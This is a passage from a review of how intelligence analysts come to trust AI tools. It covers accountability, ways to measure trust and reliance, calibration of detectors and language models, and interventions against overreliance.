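The officials trusted AI more to detect events than to establish causes, so they thought its output could justify opening an investigation or help decide where to look next, but could not justify high-stakes action by itself. This distinction is often sensible, because if AI reports that launchers have left their base, someone can check a photograph to confirm that they left but not to learn why.

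Agreement from other, interpretable sources also raised their trust, but how much it should add depends on whether those sources are independent of the tool. Suppose a flag leaves the analyst thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the launchers have moved. An independent source that is four times as likely to report a move when there has been one as when there has not should raise this to 80 per cent. A report based on the same flag should leave it at 50. As more agencies use AI, officials will find it harder to tell whether sources that agree with the tool are independent of it.

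The officials gave the AI outputs much closer scrutiny than they usually give other sources of intelligence. Caution about a new type of source is reasonable, but human agents and intercepts can mislead too. An analyst who expects tougher questions about AI has a reason to omit a useful output from her assessment, even if she trusts it herself.

The group's trust also depended on who was present. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official with less expertise said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The group considered it essential to have a specialist present to answer questions.

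Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, warns against leaving the job of understanding AI to specialists, because they may have financial or professional reasons to make AI seem more mysterious and important than it is. He gives no data on how often this happens, but a specialist from the team that built a tool is not an independent judge of it.

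The exercise involved 16 people and one scenario, so it can't show how officials in general behave, and the participants may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. That could mean officials' trust grows through habit, whether or not the tools have improved.

### Who answers for a mistake

Hughes and colleagues hold that the analysts who produce an assessment remain responsible for evaluating the tool's accuracy and error rates, however many people contribute to the tool. Participants generally thought that the final product needed little more than a statement that AI had been used. The minister can then rely on the analyst's judgement of the tool, and the analyst takes the blame if that judgement is wrong.

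Analysts may be blamed more for some mistakes than for others. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people condemn harmful actions more than harmful inaction with the same results. An analyst might therefore expect more trouble for passing on a false alert than for ignoring a true one. Suppose a false alert would do the minister as much harm as a true one would do good. The threshold formula implies that he would want to hear any alert with more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. If the analyst expects passing on a false alert to harm her four times as much as passing on a true one would help her, she will want at least an 80 per cent chance. She would then hold back an alert with a 70 per cent chance of being right, though she and the minister trust the detector equally.

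Ignoring a machine can also be disastrous. According to Kahn and colleagues, in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

Organisations can also encourage people to rely on automation. Established practice among Patriot missile crews was to favour the automated settings, and Horowitz and Kahn say this practice contributed to the accidents in the Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues argue that senior people are responsible if they write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

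Unclear rules can also discourage analysts from using AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, colleagues to validate the sources or managers to approve the product. It lists unresolved questions, such as how much confidence to attach to an AI finding and what standards apply to AI-generated text in finished intelligence. Until their agency settles these questions, analysts can't be sure that reviewers will accept work done with AI, and may decide that doing it by hand is safer.

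The evidence on accountability is indirect, because none of these experiments varied who would take the blame. A direct test would give all the analysts the same tool and tell half of them they would have to defend each decision to a reviewer.

### Security rules

Secrecy can keep an analyst from getting the information she needs to decide whom to trust. One of Dorton's participants said that his view of a tool depended on whether other units checked the quality of the data they entered. Need-to-know rules may prevent an analyst from finding out whether they did. She may also never hear that the same tool failed in another compartment.

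Security rules can also make outputs harder to check. Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study said that analysts did not make full use of open sources, partly because checking classified information against them is sensitive. An analyst who can't type a secret location into a public search engine loses a quick way to test the tool's output. These effects are plausible, but none of the studies measured how much security rules change trust.

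### When fewer people can do the work by hand

The two participants who lost trust because colleagues could no longer spot a tool's errors had good reason to, even if the tool had not changed. Suppose a tool mislabels 100 of every 1,000 vehicles, and experienced imagery analysts catch 80 of those errors before they send out their report. If their successors catch only 40, the number of errors reaching the all-source analyst rises from 20 to 60. She should trust those reports less, although the tool would perform the same in a test.

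For tasks that analysts could do themselves, Ellison recommends checking automated work against a sample they have done by hand. This works only while someone can still do the task manually. Outputs that no analyst could produce alone, such as a pattern hidden across millions of records, have no manual version to compare against.

Dorton's evidence is two people's impressions of their colleagues, and he did not test anyone's skills. Unlike his participants, junior analysts may trust the tool more, because they don't see its errors. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people who were worst at identifying aircraft were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The experiment compared different people at one time, but if the same holds for an analyst whose skills fade, she will rely on the tool more as she becomes less able to tell when it is wrong.

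## How can an analyst's trust be measured?

A manager who suspects that junior analysts rely on a tool too much could ask how far they trust it, watch what they do with its outputs, or read the software's logs. She would also need to know when the tool was right. Suppose two analysts rate their trust in the launcher detector at 6 out of 7. One works on desert, where 95 per cent of its flags are right, and the other on forest, where only 60 per cent are. The second analyst probably trusts it too much, but the manager couldn't tell that from her rating alone. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table doesn't solve this problem, because people use it to rate a tool's features, not their own trust.

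### Asking analysts

Trust is an attitude, so asking about it is the most direct way to measure it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) introduced in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system".

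Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who follow them subtract each distrust rating from 8 and then average all 12 numbers. Analysts with very different views of a tool can therefore get the same score. An analyst who thinks the detector is mediocre but harmless might rate every trust statement 4 and every distrust statement 2, which gives a score of 4.83. An analyst who depends on the detector but worries about it would also score 4.83 by averaging 6 on the trust statements and 4.8 on the distrust statements.

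Scharowski and colleagues tested whether one score was enough by showing 1,485 Americans videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which worked well and the other badly. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of exact opposites. Two scores fitted the answers better than one, though even that fit was poor by one of the usual statistical tests. A re-analysis by the US Army Research Laboratory also used two factors. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern but warn that it may come from the negative wording of the distrust statements, and they still consider a single score usable. Reporting both scores requires no extra questions, since people answer the same 12 either way.

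The scale has other flaws. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that it skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that analysts trust a tool, though a fall from 5 to 4 among the same analysts would still suggest that they trust it less. Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) point out that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the single words they tested into the scale's statements. The last statement, "I am familiar with the system", has little to do with the rest. An analyst who has used a bad tool for ten years could rate this statement 7, and her overall score would then be half a point higher than that of a newcomer who rated it 1 but otherwise gave the same answers.

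Researchers also rewrite the statements to suit their own tools. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, usually without testing the new version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily invalidate a tested questionnaire. Replacing "the system" with "the launcher detector" would probably do little harm, but an agency that dropped "The system is deceptive" could no longer compare its scores with anyone else's.

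Körber's newer, longer questionnaire, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database, has 19 statements, including "The system reacts unpredictably" and "The developers are trustworthy". The second would suit the intelligence professionals who judged tools by who built them. McGrath and colleagues instead cut the Jian scale to three statements, about whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. In one test, people read about an assistant that had recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. The short version's average score was 5.22 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one, a wider gap than on the full scale (5.05 and 3.45). An analyst could rate three statements every week without much annoyance, but none of them is about distrust.

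Both teams tested their questionnaires on members of the public who watched or read about an AI tool without using it. The differences between the good and bad tools were also extreme. Scharowski and colleagues' bad chatbot said that the sky was brown and that 50 was bigger than 5,000. A questionnaire that shows people trust this chatbot less than a good one may not detect how trust changes when accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent.

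### Watching what they do

Researchers can avoid the problems of questionnaires by recording behaviour, but they then have to interpret it. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's decisions that match the tool's. If an analyst and a tool each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82) even if the analyst never looks at the tool's answers.

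To find out whether an AI tool influenced an analyst, researchers have to record her answer before she sees its advice. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions a person changed to match the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed.

When analysts estimate counts or probabilities, researchers can use weight of advice, which is how far an analyst moves from her first estimate towards the tool's, as a share of the gap between the two. Logg and colleagues used it with national security professionals. The measure is undefined when the two estimates are the same and unstable when they are close. For example, if an analyst counts 9 launchers at a base, the tool counts 10 and she settles on 11, the weight is 200 per cent.

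A weight of 50 per cent might be too much or too little, depending on how accurate she and the tool are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to count too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate result on average is

best weight = h² / (h² + t²)

where h is the typical size of her errors and t that of the tool's (strictly, the root mean square). If they are equally accurate, she should move halfway. If the tool's errors are half the size of hers, she should move 80 per cent of the way. The weight of about 30 per cent that is usual in such research would be too low in both cases. But nobody can work this out without checking a sample of counts against the truth.

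For tools that issue alerts, Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, separates compliance, or agreeing with an alert, from a narrower sense of reliance, or agreeing with the tool when it gives no alert. False alarms mostly reduce compliance, while misses mostly reduce reliance. An analyst might promptly open every photograph the detector flags and still search all the unflagged ones herself. A measure based only on alerts would make her appear to trust the detector completely.

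Researchers can also measure how people check a tool's output by timing them, counting the sources they open or tracking their eyes. Patton describes using how often and how long people look at the automation to estimate how much they depend on it. But an analyst may stare at a tool's output because she relies on it or because she suspects it, so this measure is hard to interpret. Dstl lists heart rate and skin conductance among the things researchers can measure when analysts work with AI, but a deadline could change both without affecting trust.

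### Reading the logs

A deployed tool can log how often analysts open it, which outputs they accept or edit, whether they follow links to the sources and how long they take. These logs cover every user every day and don't depend on memory. In the cybersecurity pilot at Sandia, the survey got only one reply, but the logs showed that analysts seldom opened the new explanations.

However, frequent use is weak evidence of trust, even when the tool is optional. In Patton's three experiments, two of which involved detecting hostile ships, people could choose whether to use an automated aid. They used it more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves, but their perceived workload also affected their choice. If analysts use a summariser twice as often in a busy week, their trust in it may not have changed.

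Logs also leave out most of what happens away from the software. If an entry shows that an analyst accepted a flag after 40 seconds, she may have spent that time comparing the vehicle with a printed photograph, or she may have been on the phone. An ordinary log doesn't record her opinion before she saw the flag, so it has the same weakness as agreement. A developer could fix this by having the tool ask for her own answer first, but only in a sample of cases, because asking every time would cancel much of the tool's benefit.

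### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, combine a person's first answer, the advice, her final answer and the truth. They look only at cases in which she and the AI first disagreed, and calculate two ratios:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she adopted its advice
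- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer

Suppose an analyst and an AI tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Since there are only two possible answers, she must have been right in the other 40. The table compares four ways of responding:

| Response | Switches when AI is right (of 60) | Switches when AI is wrong (of 40) | Relative AI reliance (%) | Relative self-reliance (%) | Final answers right |
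|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Switches selectively | 45 | 5 | 75 | 87.5 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The selective analyst and the one who tosses a coin both switch 50 times, so their switch fractions are identical, but the selective analyst gets 30 more answers right. The ratios also distinguish judgement from willingness to agree. They add up to about 100 per cent for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right, however often she switches, and to 162.5 per cent for the selective analyst.

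*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the ideal as 100 per cent on both ratios. If the AI is accurate enough, an analyst who falls short of this may do worse than one who always accepts its answer. For example, an analyst with ratios of 75 and 87.5 per cent does better than one who always switches only if the AI is right in fewer than about 78 per cent of disagreements. If it were right in 95 per cent, she would get about 76 per cent of those cases right by using her judgement and 95 per cent by always switching. Patton cites several studies in which people made the combined result less accurate than the automation alone because they failed to recognise its correct recommendations.

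The AI is usually less accurate when it disagrees with the analyst than it is overall. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the analyst is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38 per cent of questions, and the AI is right in 63 per cent of those (0.24/0.38). At that rate, 100 disagreements would require about 260 questions.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI first agree, because nobody can tell whose judgement the final answer reflects. This is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it excludes some of the worst outcomes in intelligence. If the analyst and the detector both miss a launcher, the lack of an alert may convince the analyst to stop looking, and neither ratio will change. An evaluation therefore also needs to report these shared mistakes.

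### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

People who say they trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's use of the automation. If analysts' trust scores improved after an upgrade, a manager should therefore expect a smaller change in how much they use the system.

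In McGrath and colleagues' study, people read about an imagined AI system and then answered one set of questions after another. Their trust scores, together with information such as their age and the quality of the imagined system, accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in whether they intended to use it. But someone who agrees that "I can trust the AI assistant" is very likely to agree a minute later that "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that intentions are not behaviour.

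*Adjust for Trust* is a better challenge to Patton and Wickens because it found strong correlations between a user's latest trust rating and what she did next, though averaging inflated them. The timing of the rating may partly explain the strong correlations. *Adjust for Trust* also cites earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance. An analyst's opinion of AI in an annual staff survey may be a poor predictor of what she will do with today's summary, and her opinion of the last summary could be a better one.

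Self-confidence probably explains some of the gap too. Two analysts may both rate their trust in a translation tool at 5 out of 7, but one reads the language well and translates the document herself, while the other can't read it and has to use the tool. Also asking analysts how confident they are in doing the task without the tool would help to explain why they behave differently.

### Why this is harder in intelligence

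Dstl's researchers tried to evaluate AI for intelligence analysis with controlled experiments, but the experiments were less helpful than they had hoped. Few military staff were free to take part, permission took a long time, and there was often too little data for a statistically significant result. With 12 analysts, for example, the correlation between trust scores and behaviour would have to be at least 0.58 to meet the usual standard of significance. If the true correlation is as low as Patton and Wickens found, a study that small will almost certainly fail to detect it.

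Researchers have mostly developed their measures of trust on people who aren't analysts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of them used lay people or online workers, and seven of the 22 used simulated AI. Secrecy makes it hard to study analysts using real systems, because outside researchers can't see classified outputs and agencies may not publish what they learn. Unclassified exercises avoid this problem. In one, Homeland Security analysts used READIT to investigate a fictional plot. But analysts may check less carefully when nothing depends on the answer.

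The ratios also can't be calculated without a right answer, and mysteries may never have one. Dstl compares the problem to following coded clues to a secret beach and finding nobody there to confirm it is the right one. Even after the event, analysts rarely know what would have happened if the government had acted differently. If a warning leads a minister to make a threat and the launchers don't move, the warning may have been wrong, or the threat may have deterred the move.

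An agency could use old cases instead, since their outcomes are known. This works for a launcher detector but is risky for a language model, whose training data may include those outcomes. The model would then look far more reliable on past crises than it would be on a new one.

Summaries and draft assessments pose a different problem because they can be partly right. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures suit advice that people either accept or reject, and that few researchers have worked out what to use for generative AI. One approach is to split the text into claims. Suppose a summary of reports on the missile unit makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, but omits that the unit's fuel went to another base. The analyst deletes one of the two false claims and keeps the rest. Researchers could record that she kept all the true claims and removed half the false ones, but this wouldn't capture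 the missing fuel, which might matter more than both errors. They also couldn't calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, because she didn't write her own summary first.

Measuring trust can change what analysts think of a tool. In the image experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who had to correct the boxes that the tool drew thought it was less accurate than did people who only marked each box right or wrong. A trial that made analysts correct every output might therefore lower their opinion of the tool. Analysts may also behave differently if they think managers will read the logs. Dstl advises evaluators to reassure analysts that their performance is not under review, and to keep that promise strictly.

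### A minimum set for a field trial

No source offers a standard set of measures for intelligence analysts, but the research supports collecting at least these:

- for a sample of outputs, a verdict on whether each was right, from someone who doesn't know what the analyst decided
- for the same sample, the analyst's judgement before and after she saw the output
- whether she opened the sources or raw data, and how long she took
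- the three trust questions, a question about distrust and her estimate of how many outputs in 100 are right, with a separate estimate for each kind of material
- her workload, and the quality of the finished work, with and without the tool

The first two items provide the ratios, or the weight of advice if the analyst gives a number. The estimate in the fourth tests calibration directly. If the forest analyst thinks 90 flags in 100 are right and the true figure is 60, she overrates the detector by 30 percentage points. Trust questions can't be scored this way, because no rating out of 7 corresponds to 60 per cent accuracy. She should answer them several times, since trust develops as people work with a tool, as McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) stress in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. Using the full Jian scale at the start and end would add proper distrust scores.

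To measure workload, Dstl recommends the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding a task is, and suggests using it before the AI is introduced and at intervals afterwards. It also advises letting analysts help choose the measures. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should test how well people and AI perform together, not just separately. They also see promise in asking people to predict what the AI will do and interviewing them afterwards. For example, an analyst could predict which of 20 new photographs the detector will get wrong. This would show whether she knows its weaknesses or only has a general feeling about it.

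Suppose ten analysts each give a first and final answer on 40 yes-or-no cases, and that, as in the earlier example, the analysts are 70 per cent accurate and the tool 80 per cent. Their 400 answers would include about 152 disagreements with the tool, which would be wrong in about 56 of them. If the analysts kept their own answer in 49 of those 56, relative self-reliance would be 87.5 per cent, with a margin of error from about 76 to 94. The true margin would be wider, because answers from the same analyst tend to be alike. Each analyst would face only five or six of these 56 cases on average, so a single decision could move her score by almost 20 points. An agency could learn from a trial of this size how the group uses the tool, but managers would have no sound basis for ranking individual analysts.

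## How can trust be matched to actual reliability?

To match her trust to a tool's reliability, an analyst needs an accurate indication of which outputs to believe, and she has to respond to it sensibly. Suppose the launcher detector marks 50 flags "90% confident" and 35 of them, or 70 per cent, turn out to be right, so its stated confidence was 20 percentage points too high. An analyst who relied on that figure and accepted any flag with at least an 80 per cent chance of being right would accept all 50, including the 15 false ones. Correcting the figures would not help a colleague who had learned to ignore them, so getting people to use them well is a separate task.

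### Measuring the gap

The 20-point difference is the calibration gap, the average stated confidence minus the share of outputs that were right. It can be zero by accident, because overconfidence in some outputs can cancel underconfidence in others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures that avoid this. For expected calibration error, researchers sort outputs into bands by stated confidence, then average the sizes of the gaps across bands, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

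A tool can have no calibration error and still be little help. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its overall accuracy has an expected calibration error of zero, yet gives right and wrong answers the same score. Here are three detectors that are each right on 35 of 50 flags:

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
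|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 50 | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% on all 50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 30 (27 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

Only the detector in the last row helps the analyst decide what to check. She could accept the 30 flags marked 90 per cent and spend her time on the other 20. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

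Fifty flags are enough to show that "90%" is wrong, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent.

### Correcting image classifiers

Developers can often correct a classifier's confidence without retraining it, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods. Histogram binning groups test items into bands by stated confidence, then replaces the confidence in each band with the share of items that proved right. If only 70 per cent of the items marked 90 per cent were right, 90 becomes 70. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number, chosen to fit the test items. For a yes-or-no classifier whose raw score is the logarithm of the odds, dividing by 2.6 turns 90 per cent into 70 and 99 per cent into about 85. Temperature scaling makes the confidence figures more accurate, but it keeps the flags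 in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at separating true flags from false ones.

These corrections can fail when the pictures change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, with and without simulated cloud and other defects. On two sets of colour pictures, models trained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of about 2 points when the view was clear and 44 under thick cloud. For general-purpose image models, the error rose from 2 to 25. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models solved the problem. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. Under the thickest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, yet the models' confidence scores were still so high that a rule for withholding doubtful answers would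 have withheld almost none.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reported the more encouraging finding that newer image models leaned towards underconfidence and stayed fairly well calibrated as image quality fell, but it tested them on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs. An agency would have to find out which result applies to its own detector, and the developers' papers would probably be little help. None of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that Lehmann and colleagues checked reported a measure of calibration.

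### Getting a usable number from a language model

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence in an answer is to ask for a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent every time. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference between the top two that is too small to show at three decimal places. The wide spread among the other models is better evidence that an agency should test calibration separately from accuracy.

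On very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. Across 87 valid problems its average stated chance was 62 per cent, but it settled only nine, or 10 per cent. The gap may be unusually large because the model chose only problems it was confident about. It did better at ranking the problems, settling 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75 per cent or more (24 per cent) and 5 of the other 70 (7 per cent). An analyst could use such estimates to decide which leads to follow first, but couldn't report them as probabilities in an assessment.

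Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately. Standard training on problems with known answers rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.45 on average if it states 90 per cent confidence and 0.49 if it states 70. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty must have an upper limit because, without one, a model could score highest by giving wrong answers with almost no stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

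A model may already contain some of the information needed to judge how reliable its answers are. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity carried well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right, but their stated confidence hardly reflected it. Steering the stated confidence towards this internal signal substantially reduced its error. An agency could do this only with a model whose internals it can access, which rules out many commercial models.

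Analysts should give less weight to a model's hedging. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure of whether models sound less certain when their answers to a question vary between attempts. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, which the paper treats as weak agreement. A model that writes "almost certainly" in a draft may give a different answer if the analyst asks again.

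### Numbers, words and shades of grey

Even an accurate confidence estimate is no use if the analyst misreads it. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets charts that linked people to an insurgent group. The charts showed the probability of each link as a phrase such as "highly likely", a shade of grey or the thickness of a line. Participants estimated each person's chance of belonging to the group.

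| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the intended probability (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest estimates (points) | 64 | 56 | 53 |
| Same estimate when the item came up again (%) | 84 | 63 | 54 |

Words did significantly better than thickness on sensitivity and repeatability, but not significantly better than darkness. People disagreed widely in all three formats, and the amount of disagreement did not differ significantly between them.

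Participants misread the phrases for unlikely events most. In the UK vocabulary, "remote chance" means 5 per cent at most. Their median reading was 30 per cent, three times the reading for "highly unlikely", which is meant to be more probable. A tool could therefore use the official phrases correctly and an analyst could still think its least likely outcome was a serious possibility. Participants were reading English as a foreign language and had no table of meanings, but Dhami and colleagues cite a similar result for "remote chance" among British and Canadian analysts. They report that printing numbers beside the phrases has helped only moderately in other fields.

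The experiment did not involve an AI tool or test numbers as a format. Numbers leave less room for interpretation, but analysts have often resisted them. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, describes Canadian analysts who found probabilities hard to calculate and worried that they would mislead. That worry has some basis. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average, and that the model's calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects. However, showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy in Chen and colleagues' study of meal choices.

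Language models may also attach different numbers to probability phrases than people do. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* describes a comparison of 17 such phrases using GPT-4 and other models that are now old. Developers could have a model give a percentage instead of choosing a phrase, correct that percentage against test results, and display the corrected figure with the matching official phrase.

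An analyst also can't tell from a percentage why the tool is uncertain. Dreslin and Baweja distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. If the detector gives 60 per cent because cloud covers half the base, another photograph may settle the matter. But collecting more reports may not help if a model gives 60 per cent because the president hasn't made up his mind.

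In a 2025 study design for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four US national laboratories about language-model outputs that expressed uncertainty in different ways. They had published no results by early December 2026. The interviews could show which formats analysts like, but those formats may not improve decisions. Dreslin and Baweja therefore suggest a later experiment to compare how the formats affect trust, reliance and accuracy.

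### Track records and test items

A track record gives the analyst evidence that doesn't depend on the tool's own confidence, but it has to match the task at hand. In the earlier example, where 160 of the detector's 200 flags were in desert and 40 in forest, the detector was right 88 per cent of the time overall. An analyst who saw only that figure would trust it slightly too little in the desert and far too much in the forest. It would help her more to see that 24 of the last 40 forest flags were right, because she could also see how small the sample is. Those 40 flags are consistent with a true accuracy of anything from 45 to 74 per cent.

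One participant told Hughes and colleagues that a record of past uses could help analysts judge a model's accuracy. The experimental evidence for this is thin. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that a chart of past performance significantly improved decisions, but their results section gives p = 0.092, which does not meet the usual standard for significance. Keeping a record also takes work, because someone has to verify a representative sample of outputs. If analysts follow up only the flags that look doubtful, the tool will seem worse than it is.

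Hughes and colleagues propose reducing a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and combining those into one confidence rating. A busy minister may need only that rating, but the analyst needs the separate figures because a single rating could hide a difference in the model's performance between desert and forest.

When outcomes arrive too slowly to show how reliable a tool is, managers can add test items with known answers to analysts' work, such as old photographs of bases that someone later inspected. Analysts give their judgement, then learns whether they and the tool were right. This lets them see misses as well as false alarms, and gives them practice with rare targets. But if a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, 40 random items will contain only about two of its errors. Managers could include more hard cases, provided they tell analysts, who would otherwise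 think the tool is worse than it is. Managers also need a reliable way to keep test items out of real assessments. There is little evidence on how well this works for analysts using AI.

### Judging first and thinking again

If an analyst records her own judgement before she sees the tool's answer, that answer can't influence her first look at the evidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research on this and other cognitive forcing procedures, which interrupt automatic acceptance. In one-off decisions, forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those less inclined to think hard.

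Committing to an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who had answered correctly switched to the AI's wrong answer almost half the time. National security professionals may have the opposite problem. Those in Logg and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but then gave little weight to any advice. Analysts like them could be even more likely to ignore a correct tool after writing down their own judgement.

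The procedure would also cancel the benefit of a detector that searches 10,000 photographs, so it makes more sense for a few important judgements, such as whether the launchers will move.

Other prompts come after the AI's answer. A tool might require the analyst to give one reason why the answer could be wrong before accepting it. One of Hughes and colleagues' participants wanted the assessment community to put "meaningful bumps in the road" of this kind. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which forcing methods reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Analysts could easily start typing the same reason every time. A prompt probably helps more if it appears only on doubtful or important outputs and points to something analysts can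 check.

### When caution goes too far

An intervention can reduce overreliance just by making people accept less advice, whether good or bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on 400 people online. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a warning to verify it, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some received guidance that did not state the answer outright.

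The interventions reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect and made people view the advice less favourably. Leaving the answer implicit made people better at keeping their own correct answers, but they took significantly longer. People's confidence tended to rise more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. Each person was asked only four questions, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see the same warning every day.

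Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an analyst accepts 70 of a tool's 80 right outputs and 12 of its 20 wrong ones. With a warning, she accepts 60 right and 6 wrong. She now rejects ten more good outputs and six more bad ones, so the warning helps only if accepting a bad output does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as accepting a good one does good. That is probably true of a list of targets, but perhaps not of a list of articles to read.

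Interventions that apply equally to every output, such as a standing warning, are the most likely to cause this problem. Forced reflection and judgement-first procedures carry the same risk if they make it easier to reject the AI than to use it. Accurate confidence scores and separate track records can in principle reduce both kinds of error, because they give people reason to rely on the tool more in the desert and less in the forest.

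### What training can add

*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a guide for all-source analysts, argues that most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them. Analysts need enough technical knowledge to use these outputs critically, though they don't need to know how to build a model. Hughes and colleagues recommend that the UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy identify the training that analysts need. They also recommend training for decision-makers and their staff.

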